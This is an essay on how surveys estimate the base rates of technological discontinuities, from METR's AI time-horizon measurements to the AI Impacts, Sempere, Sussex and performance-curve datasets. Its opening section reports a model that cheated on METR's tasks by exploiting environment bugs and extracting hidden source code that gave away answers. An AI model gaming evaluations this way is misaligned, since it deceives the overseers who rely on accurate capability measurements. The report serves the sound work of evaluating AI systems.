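AI has no obvious unit whose cost or speed everyone would accept. One widely quoted substitute is the 50% time horizon. Evaluators time people on a large set of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and estimate the human task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, but it might finish in minutes.

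In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

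| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes measures how well the model obtains passing scores, which is not the ability the tasks were written to test.

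METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This approach is reasonable for a safety assessment but less useful for finding discontinuities, because it partly assumes that the trend held.

Horizons doubled about every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. This is a big difference for anyone planning around AI, but it is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To arrive ten years early, a model would need a horizon about a billion times longer than expected. A survey that measures jumps in years will therefore record almost none in a field moving this fast, even if the changes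 feel abrupt to the people living through them.

The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift all the models' horizons together, so it wouldn't create a false jump. Cheating is a bigger problem because some models do it more than others. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

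A horizon also depends on which tasks are in the set. In January, METR (2026) stressed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure, and acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, the tasks in the new set are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

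Figures from everyday work are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, they completed 35%. Taken at face value, this implies a 50% horizon of at most about four hours, well below even the 11.3 hours that METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks dramatically overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, partly because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. He may well be right that benchmarks overstate it, but OpenAI and METR used different tasks. OpenAI's research work doesn't have a single horizon either, since its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at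 writing code for running finished models.

An index that combines many benchmarks depends less on any one of them, but someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone.

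## What happens when people nominate the cases?

Once surveyors have chosen a unit and a metric, the simplest way to find cases is to ask people for them. AI Impacts did this for the investigation it ran from 2015 to 2020. Its researchers posted questions on Facebook and Quora, talked to people they knew, and offered money on their website for examples. They also searched Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt and noted their subjects. AI Impacts reports that this produced around ninety suggestions. Some were particular developments, such as the Burj Khalifa skyscraper, and others were trends, such as the height of buildings.

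The researchers asked for jumps, not for technologies in general. Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that a strong example would earn between $50 and $500. Entrants had to write a paragraph and give sources, ideally with measurements over time. They therefore had no reason to submit a technology that had improved smoothly, and less reason to submit a jump if nobody had measured it. AI Impacts had already listed nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors as large jumps, and it later counted both in its results.

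### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

For each suggestion, AI Impacts looked for data on related metrics. If someone had said that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, for example, the researchers might look for the strength of hooks over time, their cost, or how many fish one hook could catch. Their choice of metrics depended heavily on what data they could find, and they often set a metric aside or gave up on it. Around fifty suggestions were still unfinished when AI Impacts described its methods. The published investigation has 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

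| Stage | Number | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | Unknown | |
| Suggestions | About 90 | |
| Finished case studies | 21 | |
| Trends investigated | 38 | 100% |
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| Trends with one of at least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| Trends with one that is both large and robust | 12 | 32% |

AI Impacts reports all its percentages as shares of the trends it investigated and gives none for the earlier stages. Its results therefore don't show how many technologies would strike someone as a possible jump, or how many of the ninety suggestions were right.

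Nine of the 21 case studies contain at least one trend with a large, robust discontinuity, so counting case studies instead of trends raises the share from 32% to 43%. All 12 trends in the last row come from those nine case studies. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt produced a jump in three series on the height of structures, and the *Great Eastern* produced a jump in two series on the size of ships.

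The unfinished suggestions could change this share a lot. If each of the fifty had become one case study and none contained a large, robust discontinuity, the share would be 9 out of 71, or 13%. If all fifty did, it would be 83%. Both extremes are unlikely, but there is no good reason to assume that the unfinished cases resemble the finished ones, because AI Impacts chose cases partly by how easily it could get data.

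### One set of jumps, several rates

AI Impacts also reports the rate of large, robust discontinuities per year, per data point and per unit of progress. It calculates each rate for all the trends it could reasonably compare, and again for only those with at least one such discontinuity.

| Denominator | All comparable trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Years, averaged across trends | 0.1% | 0.2% |
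| New data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Total progress | 14% | 38% |

The rate per data point depends on how often somebody measured the technology. If a record has 50 data points and one of them is a jump, the rate is 2%. If a historian then finds 50 more ordinary measurements, the rate falls to 1%, although the technology's history is the same.

The share of progress is less familiar but probably more useful to someone who cares about a particular threshold. In her update *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020), one of the project's main authors, treats the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrived in a large, robust discontinuity. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 100, including a leap from 60 to 74. Then 14% of the levels lie inside the leap. If the point at which AI matches people at some task were a random level on a metric like this, there would be a 14% chance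 of reaching it in a leap. The figure is ten times the rate per data point because one large leap adds far more progress than one ordinary improvement.

The yearly rate of discontinuities depends on how one combines the trends. AI Impacts got 0.1% by calculating a rate for each trend and averaging the rates, and about 0.02% by pooling the years of every metric. It doesn't specify whether the pooled figure covers all discontinuities or only large, robust ones, but the two methods can give very different answers even when they count the same jumps.

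Suppose one record covers 5,000 years and another covers 100, and each contains one jump. Their yearly rates are 0.02% and 1%, which average 0.51%. Pooling them gives two jumps in 5,100 years, or 0.04%. The average counts both records equally, but pooling weights them by length, so the long record almost entirely determines the pooled rate.

AI Impacts warns that its pooled figure depends heavily on how often the records begin with thousands of years of poor data. That makes it a bad guide to a modern technology. One jump in a very short record can raise the average a lot, and a record may be short only because researchers collected data around a suspected jump. The choice between the two figures matters for forecasting. If jumps were equally likely every year, a yearly rate of 0.1% would give about a 10% chance of at least one in a century, while 0.02% would give about 2%.

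Grace also distinguishes discontinuities from the events that cause them. The 14 large, robust discontinuities came from only ten events, because some events caused more than one. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, for example, set records for both passengers and military payloads. Grace prefers to count events when she wants an absolute number, because anyone can create more discontinuities by defining more trends that are nearly the same. But events have no obvious denominator. AI Impacts found 63 events that produced a discontinuity of some kind, and did not try to count the inventions that produced none.

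### Is 32% an upper bound?

Because it looked for trends that might jump, AI Impacts says that its results may serve as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends have discontinuities. This is sensible, but it considers only how the trends got into the survey. The researchers could also have missed jumps in the trends they studied. Ignoring false alarms, the two effects combine like this:

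observed share = true share × selection × detection

Selection is the probability that a nominated trend contains a jump, divided by the probability that an arbitrary trend does. Detection is the fraction of trends with a jump in which the researchers would find it. If nominated trends are three times as likely as arbitrary ones to contain a jump, and the researchers detect 80% of those that do, an observed share of 32% implies a true share of about 13%. If nominated trends are only one and a half times as likely to contain a jump, and the researchers detect half of those that do, the true share is about 43%, so the observed share is not an upper bound.

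AI Impacts' detection of discontinuities was probably far from perfect. It followed some trends for only a small part of their history. Its record of errors in image recognition, for example, runs from 2010 to 2012, so it would miss a jump in any other year. Most of the discontinuities it found date from after 1800, which Grace says could simply reflect better data.

For another seven trends, the researchers usually had so little data that they could only ask whether a single development was plausibly a jump. They found no discontinuities in these seven, which are still included in the 38. Without them, 12 of 31 trends (39%) had a large, robust discontinuity.

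Requiring jumps to be robust removes some real jumps along with the false ones. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look like discontinuities of more than a thousand years each, but AI Impacts thinks they could easily result from gaps in what is known about early gins. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the same rule also excludes a real jump if a similar gap hides the trend before it.

It's harder to tell how strong the selection was. AI Impacts thinks its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, but the two jumps it had already listed when it offered the bounty, in nuclear weapons and superconductors, don't explain much of the result. Without those case studies, ten of the remaining 35 trends (29%) have a large, robust discontinuity. Grace takes the large number of product features found, such as sizes and heights, as some evidence that the search for discontinuities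 worked, because these features jumped more often than other metrics. She notes that product features may also be easier to measure, which would make researchers more likely both to study them and to find jumps in them.

The 32% is probably an upper bound on what the same researchers would have found in arbitrary trends over similar periods. AI Impacts similarly refers to a trend having a jump "somewhere in a chunk of its history". The figure is much less safe as an upper bound on the share of trends that jump at any time in their whole history, because a longer search can only add jumps. Grace would be surprised if more work on the same trends added or removed more than three of the ten events, but that expectation doesn't cover trends that nobody suggested.

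### When good examples are hard to find

Grace used to think that large discontinuities were rarer. Many suggested cases turned out not to be discontinuous, and few of the others looked promising, so she took this as a sign that there weren't many to find. She changed her mind when the project received better suggestions and found many discontinuities where it wasn't particularly looking for them. She concluded that the project's deliberate searches hadn't been very effective.

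Her earlier inference from the shortage of nominations would have been sound if people were good at spotting jumps. Suppose that 5 trends in 1,000 contain a large jump and people notice all of them. They will make five good suggestions, the same number as if 100 trends contained a jump and they noticed only one in twenty. A researcher who studied 40 trends for unrelated reasons could tell the difference, because they would expect to find about four jumps in the second case and probably none in the first. Jumps found by accident are therefore better evidence of how common jumps are than a shortage of nominations.

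People probably nominate technologies that were important, but importance seems to be a weak guide to discontinuity. AI Impacts, for example, examined penicillin's effect on syphilis and found no discontinuity in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. The drug may not have been much more effective than the previous treatment when patients took it, but it was far less unpleasant. That difference could matter enormously to patients without producing a jump in any data series the researchers could find.

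Grace's second reason for changing her mind is that the project's methods had become more systematic and now picked up discontinuities that weren't obvious to the eye. She judged these not robust, and says it is less clear how important they are. She would also like to see a more random sample of trends. Nominations can't supply one, however many there are. One reader responded to her update by proposing another discontinuity, chromium tanning, which is a way of processing leather.

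### Asking experts instead

A surveyor can also choose the nominators more carefully and give each group a defined area to cover. The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex did this in its survey of significant British innovations. *SWINNO* (Sjöö, Taalbi and colleagues, 2014) describes the survey as the most ambitious of its kind up to that time. Over fifteen years, the Sussex researchers collected 4,378 innovations that reached the market between 1945 and 1983.

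Groups of experts, each with knowledge of a particular industry, nominated the innovations. The survey's archive record, *Innovations in the U.K. Since 1945* (Freeman and Pavitt, 1982), reports that the innovating firms confirmed the experts' information wherever possible. The researchers gathered this information through interviews, telephone calls and postal questionnaires.

The experts were independent of the firms whose innovations they named. This was an advantage over asking firms to list their own, because managers have a reason to exaggerate. Even honest answers from firms can be unreliable. Sjöö and colleagues recount how two people at one firm unknowingly filled in the same survey and reported such different numbers of innovations that the researchers dropped the question from later surveys.

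The survey defined an innovation as a new or better product or process that had been successfully commercialised or used in the United Kingdom, wherever it was first developed. *Sectoral patterns of technical change* (Pavitt, 1984) used about 2,000 of these innovations to study how industries differ, for example in where they get their knowledge. The survey suits that purpose, but even if the experts had remembered every innovation, it could not be used to estimate how often innovations fail, because the definition requires success.

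Each group of experts also set its own threshold for what counted as significant, and these thresholds differed. If the textile experts named every improved loom while the aerospace experts named only new kinds of aircraft, textiles would appear more innovative. Pavitt therefore warned against using the survey to compare the number of innovations between industries, though he thought it could show patterns within them.

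A fixed threshold would make the industries more comparable but could distort the record over time. Sjöö and colleagues describe a list of the 100 most important Swedish innovations from 1945 to 1980. Each had to account for at least $3.5 million of its firm's turnover by 1980. An innovation from 1950 had thirty years to reach this level, while one from 1978 had two. The rule therefore makes innovation appear to slow down towards the end of the period.

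The Sussex survey's coverage was also uneven. The innovations that Pavitt used came from product groups responsible for a little over half of British manufacturing output. Their distribution across industries was similar to that of patents but not research spending, with textiles and instruments considerably overrepresented and aerospace considerably underrepresented. Freeman and Pavitt's record nevertheless lists the sampling method as "No sampling (total universe)". This is true in the sense that the researchers didn't draw a sample from a longer list, but the "universe" consists of the innovations that the experts named.

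Sjöö and colleagues point out that a survey like this misses any innovation the experts overlooked, and that experts tend to report only innovations above a certain level of importance. They call this a "significance" bias. It matters little for compiling a list of major innovations, but a great deal for estimating what share of all innovations become major.

The experts' backgrounds can also affect what they say about each case. When the researchers asked for the main sources of knowledge behind each innovation, 59% were inside the innovating firm and about 7% were public institutions such as universities and government laboratories. Pavitt thought the 7% figure understated the public contribution, partly because most of the information came from industrial experts.

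Simonetti, Archibugi and Evangelista (1995), in *Product and Process Innovations*, found that only 3.1% of the innovations in the database could be classified unambiguously as either product or process innovations. A new loom, for example, is a product for the firm that sells it and part of a process for the mill that uses it. Even when everyone agrees on the list of innovations, the number of each kind therefore depends on how the two categories are defined.

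Sjöö and colleagues used trade journals instead of expert panels for their own database. They read more than 8,600 issues of 15 Swedish journals and found 4,145 innovations that manufacturers brought to market between 1970 and 2007. Journal editors also overlook innovations and favour those that seem important, but they made their choices at the time, while some of the Sussex innovations were decades old when the experts named them. The journals can therefore preserve innovations that nobody would later think to mention, from firms that have since closed. They also covered more than 500 inventions and projects that hadn't reached the market by the end of 2007, which the Sussex definition would have excluded.

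## What happens when cases come from encyclopedias and chronologies?

People who write encyclopedias don't usually set out to list jumps, so taking cases from an encyclopedia avoids the main problem with nominations. Nuño Sempere suggested this approach after studying the *Great Eastern*. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he notes that he learned of the ship through a Facebook group because it was surprising, which made it hard to draw conclusions about base rates. He thought Wikipedia's lists of the branches of engineering and science might be a better source of cases.

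Nuño Sempere's "A prior for technological discontinuities" (2020) takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether it had plausibly seen a discontinuity and how big. He wanted a rate for all discontinuities, including those that nobody had measured, so unlike AI Impacts he didn't calculate years of progress or require numerical data.

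Sempere (2020) recorded a verdict for every technology in a public database:

| Verdict | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 (38%) |
| Possible discontinuity | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 (26%) |
| Probably none | | | | 18 (36%) |

His main result is that 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had big discontinuities, including printing, aviation, radar and aluminium. He was unsure about one of the 12, the transistor. The share is 22% without it, 38% counting all definite discontinuities of any size, and 64% counting possible ones as well. Even if the 50 technologies were a random sample and every verdict were right, the 95% margin of error on the 24% would be about 12 percentage points.

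### From 24% to about 10%

Sempere also wanted a figure to compare with AI Impacts' 32%, the share of its trends with a large, robust discontinuity. He assumed that a more thorough investigation would confirm a third of his 12 big cases. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

The 12 comes from Sempere's own reading, but the one-third figure is an assumption. It makes sense only if his big cases resemble the trends AI Impacts chose to investigate, and a researcher at AI Impacts thought they roughly did. The 32% is a share of cases that already looked promising enough to measure. Sempere had estimated something like the share of all technologies that would get that far, so multiplying the two figures is reasonable.

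The researcher could also check the assumption directly, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere rated seven of them as big and the eighth as a possible medium case. AI Impacts found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. Without the possible medium case, the rate is three in seven, or 43%, which would raise the estimate for all 50 technologies from 8% to 10%.

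Sempere replied that eight cases are very few. He took the result as a sign that he was roughly right, because a true rate of 32% would give a 27% chance of exactly three successes in eight and a 28% chance of exactly two. The result does support his estimate, but it also supports many others. The 95% interval for three in seven runs from 10% to 82%. Applied to his 12 big cases, that interval gives 2% to 20% of the 50 technologies.

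Counting the cases avoids this assumption. The three confirmed cases are 6% of the list. AI Impacts didn't study the other five big cases, and anywhere from none to all of them might pass, so the share is between 6% and 16%. This range is narrower, but it assumes that none of the technologies Sempere rated lower would have passed.

Sempere thought the robustness requirement removed too many real jumps. He was surprised, for example, that AI Impacts didn't count the fall in book prices after the European printing press as large and robust. His 10% is therefore an estimate of the share of technologies with a well-supported jump, rather than the share with any jump.

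### A yearly rate from the same list

Sempere also estimated how likely a big discontinuity is in any one year. For his technologies, the average time between first mention and first big discontinuity was 1,055 years, which suggests a rate of about 0.1% a year. He thought this average was misleadingly long because aviation, aluminium and printing have histories going back thousands of years. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The average for the remaining 11 technologies fell to 88 years, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year.

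But the 88-year average includes only technologies that had a big discontinuity, so a technology that has gone two centuries without one doesn't raise the average. If the other 38 technologies had each gone 150 years without one, there would be 11 big discontinuities in about 6,700 years of combined history, or 0.16% a year.

Sempere recognised this and said that the 1% applied only to technologies that jump at some point. He multiplied it by his 10% to get about 0.1% a year for technologies in general, a starting point that he then adjusted for AI. The 1% is not much use on its own, because a forecaster can't know in advance whether a new technology will jump. Sempere also warned that the yearly chance might not be constant. In his database, the first big discontinuity is printing in 1450 and the next is the petroleum industry in about 1850.

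### Is the list close to random?

Sempere expected the list to be mostly random because Wikipedia's editors had their own purposes and probably weren't thinking about discontinuities, so they wouldn't have selected for them. He accepted that the editors might favour technologies that come easily to mind or are prominent in the English-speaking world, but thought the list was probably good enough.

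This is a good reason to prefer the list to a set of nominations, but editors can favour technologies that jumped without thinking about jumps. A sudden advance can make a technology famous, and people are more likely to write the history of something famous. If 10% of all technologies had a big jump, and those were three times as likely as the others to be listed, 25% of the listed technologies would have jumped, which is close to the 24% Sempere found. If fame made no difference, the true rate could be 24%, and we can't tell from the list alone which of the two rates is closer to the truth.

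Gaps in the list could also have lowered the rate. Sempere's database includes roller coasters and the portable gas stove but not the telegraph, for which AI Impacts found a discontinuity of 2,085 years. The laser and the computer are missing too. Sempere suggested repeating the exercise with Wikipedia's timelines of computing, which would produce a rate for a narrower population.

The list is much less suitable for estimating how often technologies fail, because somebody who counted its failures would conclude that technologies almost always work. Perpetual motion machines are the only entry that never worked. Sempere described nanotechnology in his comments as not having started yet, but nearly everything else had found users.

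### One person's verdicts

Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities would make him see too many of them, and suggested pooling the judgments of many people. A second rater could at least show how much the 24% depends on who does the rating.

Sempere's comments suggest he might also have missed some discontinuities. In four entries, on chromatography, bladed weapons, automation and oscilloscopes, he noted that he didn't know the field or was particularly unsure. None of the four got a definite discontinuity, compared with 19 of the other 46. This would happen by chance about one time in seven, so it isn't strong evidence. But for chromatography and oscilloscopes, he wrote that any of several advances could have been a discontinuity. It seems plausible that someone who reads one article about an unfamiliar field will miss discontinuities that a specialist would recognise.

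Sempere's size ratings are also hard to check. A machine introduced in 1905 cut the cost of making glass bottles from $1.80 per gross to between 10 and 12 cents, at least a fifteenfold fall. He rated the discontinuity in glass as medium, and the one in cars as big because Henry Ford had sped up production so much. The difference may be justified, since bottles are only one use of glass, but another careful reader could easily have swapped the two ratings. He also judged technologies by different measures, such as cheapness for aluminium, efficiency for diesel cars and speed of development for radar. This let him consider what mattered most about each technology, but it also gave each one several chances to show a jump.

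A reader of the survey objected to sorting technologies this way, arguing that almost any development can look continuous with enough archival research and hindsight. Sempere answered that he hadn't gone looking for continuity. For example, he counted radar as a jump because progress was so fast, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War. He added that if he had explained away some real jumps, 24% would be a lower bound. That is true only if he hadn't also counted some jumps that weren't real, which was the error he had originally worried about.

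### When the rule for entry requires success

Wikipedia also has a timeline of historic inventions, which its editors say is for non-incremental inventions whose direct impact on history is widely recognised as "profound, global, and enduring". The rule is sensible because the timeline would otherwise be endless, but it makes the timeline almost useless for calculating several base rates.

If the editors applied the rule perfectly, every invention on the timeline would be a success, so a survey of the timeline would show a success rate of 100%. It would also show very little gradual progress, because the editors leave out incremental improvements. Recent decades would have unusually few entries, since nobody can yet know whether a new invention's impact will last. Someone who plotted entries per decade could mistake this for a slowdown in innovation, as they could with the Swedish list that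 required a certain turnover by 1980.

The timeline's entry for the light bulb credits Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison with working bulbs in 1879, and mentions that some two dozen inventors had experimented with electric lamps earlier in the century without finding a practical design. A surveyor who counts entries will record one invention and one success, while one who counts inventors will record about 26 attempts and two successes, a success rate of about 8%. The editors happened to mention the failures here, but for most entries a surveyor would have to look for them elsewhere.

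The editors don't always apply their rule strictly. The timeline includes the zeppelin, for example, which stopped carrying passengers long ago, and the lawn mower, whose effect on history is debatable. Such exceptions make the population harder to define, and they are far too few to represent the inventions that failed.

### The Historical Tech Tree

Étienne Fortier-Dubois used a more permissive rule for his Historical Tech Tree, an interactive chart of technologies and the links between them. It includes over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 connections, according to his Asterisk article *The Universal Tech Tree*. Most of the information comes from Wikipedia.

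Fortier-Dubois defines a technology as knowledge that humans created intentionally for a practical purpose and implemented in something physical. He admits that every part of the definition has exceptions. The discovery of vulcanized rubber was an accident, for instance, and software is barely physical. To decide how finely to divide technologies, he asks whether something has its own Wikipedia page. Each entry must also provide a new capability, so he includes the first modern car but not each later model.

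None of these rules requires a technology to have changed the world. The tree includes the hybrid electric car of 1900, although hybrids didn't sell in large numbers until about a century later. A technology that worked and then disappeared could therefore qualify if somebody had written a page about it.

An invention may have different dates for the idea, the prototype, the patent and the first attempt to sell it. By default, Fortier-Dubois uses the date of the first practical version. A failed invention that never reached a practical version has no such date, so it has no obvious place on the tree.

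His search method probably favours influential technologies too. He followed trails through Wikipedia by hand and recorded each invention that an article described as an improvement, application or consequence of an earlier one. This works well for finding the links he was interested in, such as the one between revolvers and early movie cameras. But a device that led to nothing appears on fewer trails, and devices that fail commercially probably lead to fewer later inventions.

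The tree also shows only the first of several independent inventions of the same technology, unless they had different consequences, so nobody could use it to calculate how often people invent the same thing twice. Fortier-Dubois wants to show how technologies led to one another, not to calculate rates, and he doubts that anyone could extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology.

Another argument for permissive rules comes from *No True Scotland*, an essay on what past societies can reveal about alternative paths of technological development. It accepts that recent societies may be more informative, but finds no defensible line between technological and non-technological civilizations. Permissive rules are also practical for a survey, because a surveyor who records the date and place of every case can leave out the ancient ones later, whereas cases missing from a narrow list are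 hard to restore.

### Do major innovations come in clusters?

Economists were arguing about lists of innovations long before Sempere's survey. They wanted to know whether major innovations come in clusters about fifty years apart, which might help explain long waves of faster and slower economic growth. Silverberg (2003) notes in *Long Waves* that there is no general agreement that the waves exist.

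People often attribute the clustering hypothesis to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, but Silverberg thinks Schumpeter almost certainly didn't hold it. He thought one radical innovation could set off a swarm of imitations and improvements. Later researchers tested a different claim, that unrelated radical innovations tend to arrive together.

The unit of analysis can determine which of these two claims a list appears to support. The economist Carlota Perez treats the electrical innovations from the 1870s to 1900 as parts of one technological system. A list with separate entries for the transformer, the light bulb and the electric tram will show a cluster in those decades and appear to support the hypothesis, but the cluster will disappear if the list covers the same history with a single entry for electrification.

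Most accounts trace research on clustering to Gerhard Mensch's 1975 work. Silverberg points out that a largely overlooked paper by Devendra Sahal appeared a year earlier, and considers its methods better than those of most later work, though Sahal had only rather short data series.

Random events often look clustered, so methods matter here. If major innovations arrived independently at an average of five per decade, some decades would have one or none and others would have eight or nine. Over two centuries, the chance of at least one decade with ten or more would be nearly 50%. Someone looking at a chart of this history could easily see a burst of innovation and search for its cause.

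When events occur independently at a constant average rate, the number in each period follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance, a measure of how much the counts differ from one period to the next, equals its mean. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) used this in *Breaking the waves* to test whether basic innovations cluster in time. They combined earlier researchers' lists into a new series and precisely defined several versions of the clustering hypothesis before testing them.

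The evidence supported only the weakest version, that the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts (overdispersion). This means that innovations are spread over time more unevenly than independent events with a constant rate would be, but not that they come in regular waves.

Even overdispersion could come from the lists rather than from history. Innovations might arrive independently at a constant rate, but historians might have studied some decades much more thoroughly than others. If they record an average of eight innovations per decade in half of the decades and two in the other half, the overall mean is five but the variance is 14. The series is then strongly overdispersed even though the rate of innovation is constant. Combining several lists may fill some gaps, but it doesn't help if all the compilers neglected the same decades.

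In a later analysis, *Cycles in basic innovations*, De Groot and Franses (2005) fitted a model with repeating waves to annual counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976. Their results suggest cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. This pattern is very different from one regular fifty-year wave, but it doesn't contradict Silverberg and Verspagen's finding, because a mixture of cycles would also make the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

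The longest cycle, at 61 years, is also the hardest to establish, because 213 years of data cover only about three and a half repetitions. Silverberg similarly says that finding a fifty-year cycle in economic data takes at least 100 to 200 years of annual figures. He suspects that waves of about fifty years may stand out because of the length of the available records, and that longer records would show longer waves.

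The choice of date for an innovation can also move it from one supposed wave to another. For light-emitting diodes, Asterisk gives three possible dates: 1927 for Oleg Losev's first working version, 1962 for their reinvention at two American companies, and 1968 for the first practical displays. The first and last dates are 41 years apart, which is most of the length of the wave that the clustering hypothesis predicts.

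## What happens when a survey reuses existing data?

Sempere used encyclopedia articles to judge jumps, partly so that he could include technologies that nobody had measured. A surveyor who wants numbers can instead collect published data series. The main such collection for technology costs is the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and his collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. A performance curve tracks a technology's cost, or another measure of its performance, over time or as production accumulates.

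The database holds the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues used to compare formulas for predicting costs. They included every series they could find in research articles, government reports and market research, subject to a few conditions. This avoids the main problem with nominations, since nobody proposed these series because they contained a jump. But a product could be included only if somebody had thought it worth pricing every year, which usually means that people were buying it.

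### What the entry conditions remove

Each series had to use the same functional unit throughout, include both price (or cost) and production, and cover at least ten years without gaps. Nagy and colleagues considered these constraints minimal, which is fair for a study of forecasting, since forecasts are hard to test on shorter or less complete records.

Requiring a constant unit excludes products that kept turning into something else and inventions that never settled into a standard product. Researchers have had to apply this condition leniently. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, reused most of the same data and point out that the television sets in it improved dramatically in quality. Dropping every questionable case would have left them little data. Requiring production figures excludes technologies with recorded prices but no recorded output.

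The ten-year condition distorts a base rate the most. If a company launches a videodisc player and withdraws it after three years, the player cannot enter the database, however carefully the company recorded its costs. Suppose that 100 new products go on sale, 60 disappear within ten years, and half of the other 40 leave a complete record. A survey of those 20 records will contain no early failures, although 60 of the 100 products failed early. The condition also excludes products that are too new and older ones with a gap in their records, but those exclusions are less related to failure.

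### Production that rarely falls

Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely falls significantly in their database. This suggests that the database is missing technologies that are being abandoned, because their sales normally fall each year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, list production growth for 51 technologies, mostly from the same source. Average growth over each technology's record was positive for all 51, and the median was roughly 12% a year, fast enough for production to double in about six years.

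Black-and-white television is on the list, although colour sets later replaced it. Its production was erratic but grew by an average of nearly 10% a year over the roughly two decades that the series covers. So a technology that buyers eventually abandoned can get into the database, but probably only through data from the years when it was doing well.

Nagy and colleagues mentioned the lack of declining technologies because it made rival explanations of falling costs harder to tell apart. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. Under a third hypothesis, from Goddard, cost depends only on the current year's production, because large factories are cheaper to run per unit.

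If cost falls by 10% a year while cumulative production grows by 20% a year, Moore's law and Wright's law both fit perfectly. Cumulative production doubles every 3.8 years, and cost falls by about a third with each doubling. If production then collapsed, cost would keep falling by 10% a year under Moore's law, almost stop falling under Wright's, and rise again under Goddard's. Wright's law made the best forecasts for the 62 technologies, with Moore's close behind, but the sample lacks most of the technologies that could have clearly distinguished the two. The absence of failures is therefore a problem for the study's own question as well as for other uses of its data.

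### Keeping solar and dropping nuclear

Nuclear and solar power came into use at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on a satellite. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has since generally risen, by a factor of two or three, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond describe this contrast at the start of their paper but exclude nuclear power from their tests because they were interested in technologies that were improving.

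| Sample | Series | Reasons for leaving cases out |
|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 | No constant unit, no production data, or less than ten unbroken years |
| Farmer and Lafond, at first | 66 | Too similar to another series |
| Farmer and Lafond, as tested | 53 | No statistically significant fall in cost |
| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | No production data (DNA sequencing) or no growth in production (electric ranges) |

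Farmer and Lafond started with a longer list because they added series from elsewhere, including the one on DNA sequencing. Their significance test then removed 13 of the 66 series. Six of the 13 were energy technologies: nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power and onshore gas pipelines. The only four energy technologies that passed were all renewable, so treating the remaining sample as typical of energy would give a very optimistic view of the sector.

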